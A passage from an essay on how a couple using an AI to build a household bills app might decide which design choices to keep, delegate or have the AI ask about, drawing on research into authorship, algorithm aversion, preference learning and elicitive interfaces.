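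Each of those two options, keeping the decision or handing it over, is a lottery with some chance of a good payoff and some chance of a poor one. Later in the session, the same people priced each lottery with no decision attached. A principal who cared only about money would have priced the two equally. On average, though, participants valued the lottery from handing over the decision about 17% more than the lottery from keeping it. Most of them valued the right to decide for its own sake. A typical principal would keep a decision worth £10 to her unless giving it away was worth about £11.70.

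Because the outcomes were sums of money and the participants priced them directly, fit can't explain the result. It's less clear what they were paying for. A principal who handed over a decision couldn't take it back, whereas Rob can overrule the AI tomorrow, so part of the 17% may reflect the value of control, which he keeps, rather than authorship. The agents were also people with interests of their own, and participants may have disliked being subject to another person's choice. It's unclear whether they would have paid as much to keep a decision from software.

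In *The “I Designed It Myself” Effect in Mass Customization*, Franke, Schreier and Kaiser (2010) studied a situation closer to the couple's, in which customers use a website to design a product that a company then makes. They asked whether customers value such products only for their better fit, or also because they designed them.

Their cleanest test held the design constant. They randomly assigned 114 business students to three groups and showed them all the same college T-shirt. The first group only bid on it. The second rebuilt the design with an online toolkit, which took 23 minutes on average, and bid on the shirt they had made. The third also rebuilt it but then bid on the ready-made version. The bids were binding. Each student drew a price at random and had to buy the shirt at that price if their bid was at least as high, so they gained nothing by bidding more or less than the shirt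 was worth to them.

Students who only saw the shirt bid €4.75 on average, while those who rebuilt the design and bid on their own copy offered €6.85, 44% more. Those who rebuilt the design but bid on the ready-made shirt offered €5.26, which wasn't significantly different from €4.75. Familiarity with the design or a good mood after making it should have raised this last group's bids too, so neither is likely to explain why students bid more for their own copies.

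Another experiment, with 129 students, used two designs, one of which students liked more than the other.

| Design | Average bid on a ready-made shirt | Average bid on a shirt they had rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Liked more | €5.35 | €10.25 |
| Liked less | €5.24 | €7.18 |

Franke and colleagues conclude that a better fit strengthens the effect of making something yourself. In the ready-made column, students who hadn't made the shirt would pay only €0.11 more for the design they preferred. This probably reflects the shirts more than fit in general, because even the preferred design scored just 2.85 out of 5. Even so, it would be odd to conclude from these results that fit is all people want from a customised product.

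These two experiments separate how well a product fits a person from whether that person made it, but making something isn't quite the same as authoring it. The students who copied a T-shirt put in some work but made no design choices, and the identical shirt they ended up with still felt like theirs. So Rob might feel proud of an app after an evening of typing in bills and dragging boxes around, even if the AI made every design decision.

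Two of the other experiments gave people real choices, but this also changed how well the product fit their taste. Among 116 students, those who designed the graphics for a pair of skis bid €74.42 for their design, while those who picked from 28 professional designs bid €45.89. The students who made their own designs also thought their skis matched their taste better. In the statistical analysis, pride in the result and better fit each accounted for part of the gap in bids, but effort did not.

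In the other experiment, 66 students designed watch faces. Half chose from set menus, which still allowed 4,320 combinations, and bid €19.21. The rest could also upload pictures and draw whatever they liked, and bid €30.34. This is the best evidence that freedom to choose has a value of its own. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how well each student thought the watch suited them, but a statistical adjustment is weaker evidence than holding the design constant.

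People may also enjoy designing things. Franke and Schreier (2010), in *Why Customers Value Mass-customized Products*, had 186 people design scarves and then bid on them in an auction. The bids depended on how well people expected the scarf to fit their preferences and on how much they said they had enjoyed designing it. If an AI builds an app within a few minutes from a one-sentence request, the user has little time to enjoy designing it.

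Franke and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that customers who only state their preferences and leave the design to the software may not feel that they created the product. This is the closest they come to the case of Rob, who stated hardly any preferences. They also interviewed 37 students who had designed a T-shirt, a scarf or a phone cover. Of those who used the T-shirt toolkit, which allowed the least freedom, 46% gave being the originator as a reason for liking the product, compared with 90% for scarves and 79% for phone covers.

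All participants in the five studies by Franke and colleagues were business students, and those who bid did so straight after finishing. The studies therefore don't show whether the pride would last through six months of using a bills app, which few people show to their friends. The pride also belongs to whoever did the designing. If Rob spends a weekend shaping the app, he may come to value it well beyond its usefulness, while Nadia is like the students who bid on a ready-made shirt.

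### What each argument protects

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly defending different things.

| Argument | What it protects | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is the better designer | Fit | Where the answer depends on the couple |
| Attention is scarce | The couple's time | Where a bad choice would cost more than the time saved |
| There is no settled preference to override | Nothing; it denies that fit is at risk | Where trying the app would create a preference |
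| People hire architects and tailors | Control, and authorship of the aims | Where nobody set any aims |
| Taste requires acquaintance | Fit, because people try things before judging them | Where nobody can experience the decision, such as where data is stored |
| Nguyen's argument from engagement | Authorship | Where people only want the result |
| People pay to keep decisions (Bartling and colleagues) | Authorship and control together | Where they can overrule the choice later |
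| People value what they designed (Franke and colleagues) | Authorship, or at least the feeling of it | Where someone else did the designing |

None of the arguments for deferring gives Nadia and Rob a reason to give up control, and two of them depend on keeping it. Accepting the greens to save time is sensible because they can change them later, and hiring an architect is compatible with autonomy because the client can say no. If they care only about fit, they can let the AI choose the look of the app and then judge it by using it. If Rob wants the app to be his own work, he has to make more choices himself. In either case, they still have to decide for themselves how to split the bills.

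## Choosing which decisions to keep

Nadia and Rob can handle each of the fifteen decisions in one of three ways. They can keep it, which means settling it themselves before the AI builds anything. They can have the AI ask about it, which means the AI sets out some options and they pick one. Or they can hand it over and look at the result later. Handing over counts as delegation here because they can still overrule the AI.

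Before they can sort the decisions they need to know what these are, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the AI which choices it would otherwise make by itself. What matters then is how much people differ on each choice, how often the couple will meet the result, how hard it is to reverse, and whether either of them cares about having made it. They could go through the list like this:

1. If either of them would mind learning that the AI had made the choice, even if it chose well, they keep it.
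2. For every other choice, they estimate what a wrong default would cost them and how much effort it would take to decide.
3. If deciding would take more effort than a wrong default would cost, they hand the choice over.
4. If the wrong default would cost more, they have the AI ask.

Nadia should go through the list too. Rob typed the request, and he could easily hand over something that she would have kept.

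### When a decision is worth the effort

The comparison in the middle of that procedure can be written as a rule. Setting authorship aside, a decision is worth making if:

chance that the default is wrong × cost per use × number of uses > effort of deciding

A default is wrong here if it fits the couple badly, so the left side is how much fit they can expect to lose. The chance of a wrong default depends largely on how much people differ. The number of uses depends on how often the couple encounter the result and how easily they can reverse it, since a wrong default no longer affects them once they change it.

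The numbers below are invented. They count annoyance as the time the couple would give up to avoid it.

| Decision | Chance the default is wrong | Cost per use | Uses before they change it | Expected cost | Effort of deciding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | 50% | 5 seconds of extra tapping | 28 (both open the app daily for two weeks) | 70 seconds | 10 minutes | Hand over |
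| A missed chore | 50% | 10 minutes of bickering | 20 | 100 minutes | 10 minutes | Ask |
| Where the data sits | 20% | 5 hours of retyping lost records | 1 | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | Ask |

Users should let the AI choose the first screen, even though it's probably the decision they'd most enjoy arguing about. They'll soon notice a bad one and can replace it in a minute, but this only works if they do replace it. If they put up with the wrong screen for a year, they'll open it 730 times and the expected time lost rises to about 30 minutes, three times what it would take to decide for themselves. So people who rarely ask for changes should make more of the decisions at the start.

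A bad rule for missed chores does more harm because the household might have twenty squabbles before realising that the app is causing them. They'll discover a bad choice about the data only when the tablet breaks, and by then it's too late to choose differently.

These estimates are rough, but all three results hold if any one of the numbers is doubled or halved. Doing the sums for all fifteen decisions would take longer than making some of them, so the couple should do them only when they're unsure.

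### What the calculation leaves out

If the AI guessed the couple's preferences perfectly, the chance of a wrong default would be zero. The left side would then be zero, and under the rule they should hand over every decision, including how they share the rent. This is because the rule measures how well a decision fits their preferences and leaves out the value of making it themselves. But most participants in Bartling and colleagues' experiment gave up some money to keep a decision, and people who enjoy designing may not see the effort as a burden at all. The value of having chosen could be added to the left side, but it's hard to express in minutes, so the procedure deals with it before any arithmetic.

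The rule also adds the couple's losses together. Suppose their shared bills come to £1,800 a month. An equal split costs them £900 each. Nadia earns twice as much as Rob, so a split by income costs her £1,200 and him £600. If they would have agreed to split by income, the equal default costs Rob an extra £300 a month and saves Nadia £300. Their combined loss is zero, so under the rule they shouldn't discuss the split, although they obviously should.

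The couple can also be wrong, so making a decision themselves improves the fit only if they are more likely than the AI to get it right. If the AI would be wrong about missed chores half the time and Rob would be wrong 40% of the time, the calculation should use the difference, 10 percentage points. The expected benefit of deciding then falls from 100 minutes to 20.

Rob might well be wrong, because he is partly choosing for Nadia. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested how well people predict which jokes someone else will find funny. Recommender systems, which predict a person's preferences from data about many people, did better than strangers, friends and family.

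In a column for Valley News (2016), Cass Sunstein describes one of the experiments. The researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors at a Chicago museum, mostly friends or relatives. Everyone rated the same 12 jokes, saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. The system also made its predictions from four ratings, after learning from 454 people how ratings of some jokes relate to ratings of others. The people did fairly well, but the system did better, though perhaps not by much. *It's No Joke* quotes an article by Dina Gerdeman in Forbes that gives the system's accuracy as 61% and people's as 57%.

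The system in these experiments had a sample of the person's taste, but the AI that builds Rob's app has one sentence from Rob and nothing from Nadia. The experiments therefore don't show that its defaults will suit her better than Rob's guesses. They also compared the system with other people's predictions, so they don't show that an AI knows Nadia's taste better than she does, and Rob can ask her.

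### What people want to keep

Yeomans and colleagues found that people were averse to relying on recommender systems, even though the systems were more accurate than people. This was partly because they believed they understood a human's way of making recommendations better than a computer's.

The aversion seems to depend on the task. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) describes six experiments with over 56,000 participants in total. In one, the researchers ran Facebook ads for dating advice and financial advice, from either a human or an algorithm. For dating, 2.1% of people clicked on the ad for human advice and 0.5% on the ad for algorithmic advice. For finance, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%. The researchers' explanation is that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, meaning open to interpretation and dependent on opinion or intuition. People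 also seem less willing to rely on algorithms when the stakes are higher.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference. People used algorithmic advice more than human advice in direct comparisons. But one of the tasks, estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph, has a factual answer, so the two sets of results may be compatible.

Nadia and Rob's reluctance to hand over a decision is an unreliable guide to whether they should keep it, because it depends on how somebody describes the task. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that Castelo and colleagues compared two ads for an algorithm's dating advice, and that more people clicked the one that said quantifiable data was the best way to choose whom to date. Similarly, Rob might want to choose a layout himself if the AI calls it a matter of taste, but let the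 AI choose if it calls the layout "optimised for readability".

It's also unclear whether people who refuse to delegate a decision are protecting authorship or fit. *The Decisions We Keep for Ourselves*, an essay by someone whose company is developing software that rewrites itself, applies this research to software teams and concludes that they "resist surrendering authorship". Castelo and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that people expect algorithms to be bad at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion. Someone who refuses for that reason is worried about fit. But they add that evidence of an algorithm's superior performance may not convince people when a task seems subjective, so the essay's view could be partly right.

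A newer survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), covers whole tasks rather than advice. It used 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed 289 American adults one from each area. Participants rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The average was highest for travel (2.40) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Creative work averaged 1.93.

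A bills-and-chores app falls between household management and personal finance, which averaged 2.09 and 2.07, both close to "a moderate amount". But people disagreed a lot. In personal finance, 18.7% of responses were for the AI doing none of the task and 17.0% were for it doing all of it. An AI building a bills app therefore can't assume it knows how many decisions a user wants to keep.

Wheeler and colleagues also found that each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with wanting 0.08 points less. These are correlations from a single survey, but they suggest that people keep tasks for themselves mainly because they doubt the AI, and only a little because they would miss doing them. That fits Castelo and colleagues' explanation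 better than the essay's.

The paper emphasises "bounded autonomy", where the AI does much of the work but a person keeps the final say. For example, one participant wanted an AI to find times for appointments but get approval before confirming any. Participants who wanted some AI involvement were asked how the AI should do the task. In 48.0% of the usable answers they wanted it to carry out the task, in 66.2% they wanted help or collaboration, and some wanted both. They explicitly asked to review, approve or overrule what it did in only 8.8%. People may take that right for granted, but the evidence that they want it is weaker than the paper's emphasis suggests. The scenarios were also all hypothetical, and most participants already liked AI.

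Still, the paper usefully distinguishes execution (how much of the task the AI performs) from authority (whether its important actions need a person's approval). Nadia and Rob can let the AI write every line of the app and still require it to get their approval before sending their records to a company's server.

### What professional developers keep

Professional developers could make every design decision themselves, so their choices about which ones to give to an AI are informative. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with coding agents and surveyed another 99. Two of the 13 were only fixing bugs. The other 11 all controlled the design, most by writing the plan themselves and some by revising the agent's draft. Two developers had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry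 out more than six at a time.

The researchers then counted how many survey respondents mentioned each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for agents.

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Writing boilerplate (routine code that many programs need) | 25 | 0 |
| High-level planning, such as the design of a project | 13 | 23 |
| Business logic and tasks that require knowledge of the field | 2 | 15 |
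| Replacing human expertise or decision-making | 0 | 12 |

These developers mostly handed over work where people rarely disagree about the right answer and kept the decisions that depended on the particular project. Many who used agents for planning wanted a discussion. One asked the agent to challenge a proposal and double-check it, which resembles the middle option of having the AI ask.

Huang and colleagues recruited the survey respondents through AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, so hostility to AI probably doesn't explain their caution. But the respondents' experience of agents dates from 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that some of the "unsuitable" counts must be out of date. Other reasons for keeping control don't depend on how capable the agent is. One respondent, for example, reviewed everything independently because they were responsible for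 whatever they delivered.

Rob can't copy these developers entirely. Of the 99 respondents, 65 cited their own expertise as critical to using agents well, and he has none in software. If the AI showed him a 70-step plan, he would probably approve it without understanding it. But business logic means the rules a program applies to its users' affairs, and in this app those rules are about rent and washing-up, which Nadia and Rob know more about than any developer does.

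### The level at which a novice should decide

Even when a couple want to keep a decision, they may not know enough to make it in the terms a programmer would use. Randall, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2007), in *Research Note—User Design of Customized Products*, tested this with laptops. Some customers set design parameters directly, such as the amount of memory. Others stated how important their needs were, and an algorithm recommended a combination of parameters. Among people who set parameters, those with more expertise got laptops that suited them better. Novices got better results by stating their needs than by setting parameters.

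For the reminder schedule, this supports telling the AI only that neither of them likes nagging. But the AI has to guess whether that means one reminder before each bill or none at all, so Rob should ask it what schedule it chose. A wrong guess was less of a risk in the experiment, because a laptop has a fairly fixed set of parameters and the algorithm only had to find the best combination.

Novices should sometimes do more than state their needs and leave the rest to the AI. Rob, for example, is a novice about databases but knows his own household. In *User Learning, "Sticky Information," and User-Based Design*, von Hippel (1995) argues that good design requires combining information about what users need with information about possible solutions. He calls information "sticky" when it is very hard or impossible to transfer. Nadia and Rob know how they feel about money but would find it hard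 to explain in full, while the AI can supply the knowledge of how to store data. The right level for a decision therefore depends on which kind of knowledge it mostly requires.

Users should decide where their data is stored by considering the consequences, because they can't usefully choose between two database services. They can say whether their records must survive a broken tablet and whether they mind a company holding them, and the AI can then pick a service that fits their answers.

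The parameter for the bill split is already in terms Rob and Nadia understand. If Rob asks only for a "fair" split, the AI has to decide whether that means equal shares or shares in proportion to income, which he and Nadia were supposed to decide. They should agree on the split and tell the AI exactly what it is.

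## Letting the AI learn one person's taste

It is easier to tell an AI to split the bills by income than to tell it how a screen should look, because people often know which of two screens they like but can't explain why. An AI could learn Nadia's taste from a few of her choices and use it to decide whatever she leaves open. This would weaken the argument that accepting defaults defeats the purpose of personalised software, because each default would be a guess about Nadia in particular.

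Peng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, built a system that tries to do this from eight choices.

### How much people disagree about screens

Learning one person's taste is only worthwhile if tastes differ. To measure how much they differ, Peng and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro design 400 phone screens from 100 written descriptions. They paired up the screens made from the same description, which gave 600 pairs. Twenty people with professional experience of interface design picked the better screen in every pair.

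On average, any two of these people agreed on 62.4% of the pairs. This sounds fairly high, but two people tossing coins would agree on about 50%. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.624 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.248

A kappa of 0 means that people agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. These 20 people scored about 0.25, which is the score they would get if every pair of screens split them roughly 15 to 5.

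The same is true beyond screens. According to *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, studies commonly find that individual differences explain at least half the variation in aesthetic judgements. People also seem to agree less about man-made things than about faces and natural landscapes. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* cites earlier figures for how closely one person's ratings track the group's average: 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, about 0.4 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks.

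Agreement also depended on the kind of screen. Two people agreed 72% of the time about forms, 66% to 68% about lists and search screens, and only 54% to 57% about login screens, media players and pages of terms. With chance at 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.44 for forms and roughly 0.1 for login screens. Nadia and Rob's app would be mostly forms and lists, so the AI has a better chance than usual of pleasing them both with the same screen.

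Most of the preferences were mild, with people calling one screen "better" rather than "much better" in about three-quarters of the judgements. However, people used the scale very differently. One person gave the milder answers 6% of the time and another 99.5%. If Nadia's preferences about appearance are also mostly mild, a wrong guess will usually matter little to her.

The researchers then asked the same people to explain their choices on the 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly, and 13 people did. They cared about much the same things, such as readable text, clear sections and an obvious main button. They disagreed about how much a screen should show at once, whether light or dark colours look more trustworthy, and whether large pictures add warmth or get in the way. Some wanted one prominent button, while others found such screens underpowered. People also used the same words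 for different things, so Nadia and Rob could both ask for a "clean" screen and have different screens in mind.

Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent answers rather than differences in taste. On the contested pairs, some people switched their choice when they saw the same or a similar pair again, and anyone who answers inconsistently will disagree with everyone more often. The kappa of 0.25 therefore reflects both inconsistency and differences between people, and only the differences are worth learning.

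### How eight comparisons become a profile

Eight answers are far too few to train a model on, so the system treats a new user as a weighted mixture of the 20 earlier ones. If Nadia tends to answer as two of them did, those two count for more when the system predicts what she will like. It works like this:

1. Every earlier user starts with the same weight.
2. The system picks the pair of screens that it expects to reveal the most about which earlier users Nadia resembles. A pair that everybody answers alike would reveal nothing.
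3. Nadia picks a screen and indicates how strongly she prefers it.
4. The system multiplies each earlier user's weight by the probability that this user would have given Nadia's answer. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%, which is an application of Bayes' rule.
5. Nadia and the system repeat this until she has answered eight comparisons.
6. To compare two new designs, the system finds the 100 earlier pairs that look most like them and averages the earlier users' verdicts. Closer matches and users with more weight count for more.

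This invented example has three earlier users and two comparisons, and it ignores how strong the preferences are. Nadia first picks a dense screen over a roomy one, then a light screen over a dark one.

| Earlier user | Starting weight | Chance of picking the dense screen | Weight after Nadia picks it | Chance of picking the light screen | Weight after Nadia picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 33.3% | 90% | 60% | 30% | 36% |
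| Ben | 33.3% | 45% | 30% | 80% | 48% |
| Chloe | 33.3% | 15% | 10% | 80% | 16% |

In the first update, the system multiplies Ana's weight of one third by 90% to get 30%. The same calculation gives 15% for Ben and 5% for Chloe. These add up to 50%, so the system doubles them all so they total 100%.

Suppose the AI then makes two possible first screens for the bills app, A and B, and the system finds two earlier pairs that resemble them. A verdict of +2 means the earlier user much preferred the screen resembling A, and −2 means they much preferred the one resembling B.

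| Earlier pair | Weight for similarity | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average with equal weights | Average with Nadia's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer match | 75% | −1 | +2 | −2 | −0.33 | +0.28 |
| Looser match | 25% | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | +0.52 |
| Combined score | | | | | −0.25 | +0.34 |

With equal weights the score is negative, so the system would choose B. With Nadia's weights it chooses A, mostly because she resembles Ben.

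### How much the eight answers help

Peng and colleagues first tested the system on the judgements they already had. They treated each of the 20 people in turn as a newcomer, used the other 19 as the earlier users, and predicted the newcomer's choices on 120 pairs set aside for testing. The system was right about 61% of the time with no answers from the newcomer and about 62% of the time after eight, a gain of roughly one correct prediction per person. GPT-5.2 scored 59% without any examples of the newcomer's choices and did worse with them.

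Even 62% is low. If the group typically split about 15 to 5, a system that always picked the majority's favourite would be right roughly 75% of the time, without any information about the newcomer. So the system still has a lot to learn about what people in general like, apart from anything specific to Nadia.

The results looked better when the researchers tried the system on newly generated screens. Twelve new designers described the interfaces they like, usually in a few dozen words, and answered eight comparisons each. They then compared screens produced in four ways for 20 new descriptions.

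| How the AI produced the screen | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| It knew nothing about the user | 41.25% |
| It read the user's written preferences | 47.5% |
| It read the written preferences and made 16 screens, and an AI judge picked one using the same text | 50.9% |
| It made the same 16 screens, and the system picked one using the eight comparisons | 60.35% |

The last two methods picked from the same 16 screens but chose the same one in only 23 of 240 cases. Participants preferred the system's picks to those based on their own written preferences, perhaps because a short description leaves out the trade-offs. For example, some people who said they preferred minimal screens chose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier.

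Giving an AI written information about a user can make the user like its output less. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared chat models and found that people chose a model with information about them in its instructions less often than a generic one, although they did prefer models that had received further training. An AI that has read a year of Rob's complaints about notifications therefore won't necessarily make an app he likes more.

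But the four methods Peng and colleagues compared did not include the system with equal weights for all the earlier users, which is the comparison that matters most here. That version would have reflected designers' general preferences but not the participant's, and it was right 61% of the time in the first test. It might have won almost as often as the personalised version. The test shows that a system trained on people's choices can pick better screens than a general-purpose AI reading a description, but not how much the eight answers contributed. Peng and colleagues point out that models with similar accuracy on pairs can still produce different results when they select designs, so the answers may have contributed more than the one-percentage-point difference in accuracy suggests.

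An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), gives better evidence that individual taste can be learned. It also had 20 designers judge 600 pairs, and its agreement figures are identical. It evidently uses the same set of judgements, so it doesn't independently confirm how much people disagree, but it does add a comparison between personal and pooled training data. The researchers trained one model for each designer on 360 of that designer's own judgements, and another model on everybody's. The personal models predicted their designer's choices correctly 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the pooled model, which had 20 times as much data.

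However, when the models also had to predict how strong each preference was, the pooled model did better, by 41.2% to 34.4%. Nadia would need most of an hour to give 360 judgements. The personal models were also slightly less accurate at predicting choices than the 2026 system was before it had any answers from the user. A better method seems to have helped at least as much as personal data.

### Marking what is wrong with a screen

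People can also convey their taste by criticising a design or changing it. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) had 21 designers give feedback on AI-made screens in four ways, for about ten minutes each. The researchers turned the feedback into pairs of screens, one better and one worse. For the comments and marked-up screens, an AI made the better version by following the designer's suggestions. Six researchers then judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which screen was supposed to be better.

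| Kind of feedback | Number collected | How often the researchers agreed with the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the better of two screens | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Writing comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Marking part of a screen and commenting on it | 181 | 63.6% |
| Editing the screen directly | 64 | 76.1% |

Choosing between a flawed screen and a repaired version of it is easier than choosing between two flawed screens, so the high figure for editing doesn't mean that people share the same taste.

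Wu and colleagues then trained a separate copy of the same AI model on each kind of feedback. The model trained on marked-up screens produced the best designs and the one trained on simple choices produced the worst, even though the latter had about six times as many examples. The same six researchers judged these designs too, so the ranking partly reflects their taste.

Wu and colleagues wanted a model that designs better for everyone, and disagreement between designers is noise for that purpose. Peng and colleagues' system relies on such disagreement to tell users apart. Simple choices can therefore be useful for learning about Nadia even when they are poor training data for a general model. But once she has an app in front of her, marking the part that annoys her is probably more useful than eight comparisons of other screens. She can write "Make this text larger" in a few seconds, which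 gives the AI a specific change to make, and she has made that decision herself.

### Fit without authorship

If the technique improved until eight answers were enough to predict Nadia's choices almost perfectly, the AI's defaults would fit her, at least in appearance, but she would have done little of the designing herself. She would have answered questions about screens from other apps, and the system would have used her answers to design her own screens. She might not recognise the preferences that produced the layout.

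Medical ethicists have debated a similar case, software that would predict which treatment patients would choose if they were able to decide. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes one view that respecting a patient's autonomy only requires getting the right answer, and another that how the answer is reached also matters. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, argue that even a highly accurate prediction counts for less than a decision the patient deliberately made in advance, because making that decision was an act of self-determination, while a prediction is only evidence of what the patient would want. They accept predictions as an aid when the patient left no explicit guidance.

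A prediction is harder to justify in Nadia's case because she can be asked. But a wrong colour is much less serious than a wrong treatment, so she may reasonably prefer a good guess to another question. She needn't lose any control either. One of Peng and colleagues' prototypes lets users override the learned colours and spacing by hand and uses each change as further evidence of what they like.

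A more practical problem is that the system learns from first impressions. The 20 people judged 600 pairs in 90 to 120 minutes, or 9 to 12 seconds per pair. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (Gao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2026), 17 people with a background in design tried out pairs of working websites. They spent about 55 seconds on each pair and still agreed little, scoring 0.308 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Quick judgments therefore probably don't explain all of the disagreement.

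But even a minute is too short to show how well a screen suits someone. Nadia could pick the denser screen every time and still tire of it within a month. Pictures may not be enough either. *PerceptUI* (2026) found that AI judges working only from screenshots of generated websites agreed poorly with people's preferences, and suggests that some preferences depend on how a site works in use. Some of Nadia's answers may also reflect preferences that she formed only because the system asked.

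Predicting Nadia's taste from other people's may also seem odd, since she and Rob wanted to get away from designs made for other people. Critics raised a related objection to predicting a patient's wishes from those of demographically similar people. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) responds by proposing a model trained on data about the individual patient.

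For screens, a simpler reply is that a mixture of other people's verdicts can predict an individual's well. In the invented example, the system picked a different design once it had weighted the same verdicts from Ana, Ben and Chloe for Nadia. If its predictions are right, the design fits her, whoever supplied the data. The mixture can also be made of scoring functions instead of individual people's verdicts. *LoRe* (2025) describes a method that learns a set of shared scoring functions from many users, then estimates from a few answers how much each function should count for a new user.

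A mixture's predicted score always lies between the lowest and highest scores that the earlier users would give, because the weights can't be negative and add up to 100%. If all 20 of them disliked a certain kind of screen, the system couldn't predict that Nadia would love it. A larger and more varied group would help, especially as these 20 all had design experience. The system can also pick only from the screens the AI has made. If all 16 show debts in red, learning that Nadia hates red won't get her a different colour.

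The system also learns the taste of whoever answers, so if Rob does the eight comparisons, Nadia gets a screen chosen for Rob. If they each answered, their phones could show different first screens, but they would still need the same rule for splitting the bills. Comparing pictures of screens wouldn't show the AI which rule they both consider fair, however many comparisons they made.

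## Having the AI ask before it decides

The AI could ask Nadia and Rob which rule for the bills they consider fair. Ong and Vikati found that coding agents seldom ask, but an agent that asked about everything would be tiresome. People also often can't answer well, because they don't form some preferences until they see an alternative and never mention some of those they already have.

### Why people don't say what they want

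In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds. They showed ten people the same interfaces, which Claude had made in advance. The interfaces explained credit scores, helped draft a scholarship letter and planned a birthday party on a budget of $150. The researchers asked what each person would keep or change, and the ten made 332 requests for changes.

The largest group of requests, 123, concerned how something behaved. For example, one person wanted to type in their own numbers and see the result. Another 34 requests were about whether a part of the interface should exist. People also wanted different things from the same part. One participant wanted to open a slice of the party budget's pie chart and see a smaller pie inside. Another wanted a plain list instead of the chart, because what to buy mattered more to her than percentages.

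Anyone asked to suggest changes will probably think of some, so many of the 332 suggestions may have mattered little. The participants' reasons for not asking for changes until prompted are more informative. One said that shadows and rounded edges made an interface look like a finished product, so it didn't occur to him that he could change it. Plain boxes would have had the opposite effect. Another couldn't think of anything better after seeing one design.

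Others knew what they wanted but were afraid to ask. One participant worried that the AI wouldn't know which part he meant and would redesign everything, so he would only bring up big issues. Another had once asked for an addition, got a rebuilt interface, and concluded that editing wasn't possible.

Another reason for Nadia to keep quiet about the red debts is that Rob is the one who talks to the AI. He could easily take her silence for approval.

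### Six ways to vary how an AI asks

Kim and colleagues call an interface "elicitive" if it contains invitations to change it. They describe six ways these invitations can vary. The examples from the bills app are invented.

| What varies | Meaning | In the bills app |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How finished the interface looks when the AI asks | A sketch in grey boxes; the full-colour screen |
| Saliency | How noticeable the question is | A small question mark by the chores; a panel over the whole screen |
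| Amount | How much the AI asks at once | One question; ten |
| Frequency | How often it asks, and whether a question comes back | Once; again after each change |
| Assertiveness | How hard it presses for an answer | A hint that the rule can change; no app until they choose |
| Placement | Which part the question is attached to | One bill; the list of bills; the whole app |

Ditto, a research system, sets these for each question. It can ask before it builds anything, or show a rough sketch first. It also generates an interface, reviews the decisions it made, and attaches questions to those that seem worth raising. Each question disappears once the user answers it.

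Ditto doesn't ask about decisions that the user has already specified or that follow a clear convention. This spares people some obvious questions, but dividing a bill equally is also a clear convention, so a system like this could ask Rob about the calendar and never ask about how to split the bill. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Ditto may ask a well-designed question about something unimportant and miss an important need.

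### What people did with the questions

Twelve people each used Ditto for three tasks they chose themselves, one each in learning, writing and planning. Across the 36 sessions, Ditto showed them 330 marks (questions or suggestions attached to the interface), and they acted on 139 (42%). Of the 169 preferences they rated, participants said that 63% had emerged from seeing the mark and that they already had the rest in mind. One participant would probably have been satisfied with the original interface if no alternatives had appeared.

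That remark may mean that the marks helped people find designs that suited them better, or that the marks made people dissatisfied with designs that were fine. In 79% of their choices at a mark, people picked an alternative the system had offered, so the AI still had a lot of influence over the result. Kim and colleagues showed that questions bring out preferences, but not that those preferences last. They also didn't compare Ditto with a version that asked nothing, or measure whether the final interfaces worked any better.

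How the system asked also affected how often people responded. They acted on 50% of the marks that interrupted them and 37% of the quieter ones. They acted on 24% of marks at the first showing, but on only 13% to 15% when the system repeated a mark they had passed over. The rate for rough sketches was high, at 47%. People generally preferred marks that proposed an alternative to marks that only signalled the AI's uncertainty. One participant asked for "better questions, not more questions", and showing more marks didn't consistently get more responses.

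A mark could be useful even if nobody acted on it. Participants rated the marks they ignored almost as welcome as the ones they used, 3.97 against 3.98 out of 5. Some had looked at the alternatives and decided that they liked what they had. If Nadia sees a calendar, compares it with the list and keeps the list, the app stays the same, but her authorship has increased because the list is now her choice.

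The marks didn't capture everything people wanted. Participants typed 54 requests of their own, and 17 of these asked for some way to give more input, such as a survey or a comment field. The researchers also identified 11 preferences that participants never expressed. One participant thought three tabs could be merged but was "too lazy to edit that".

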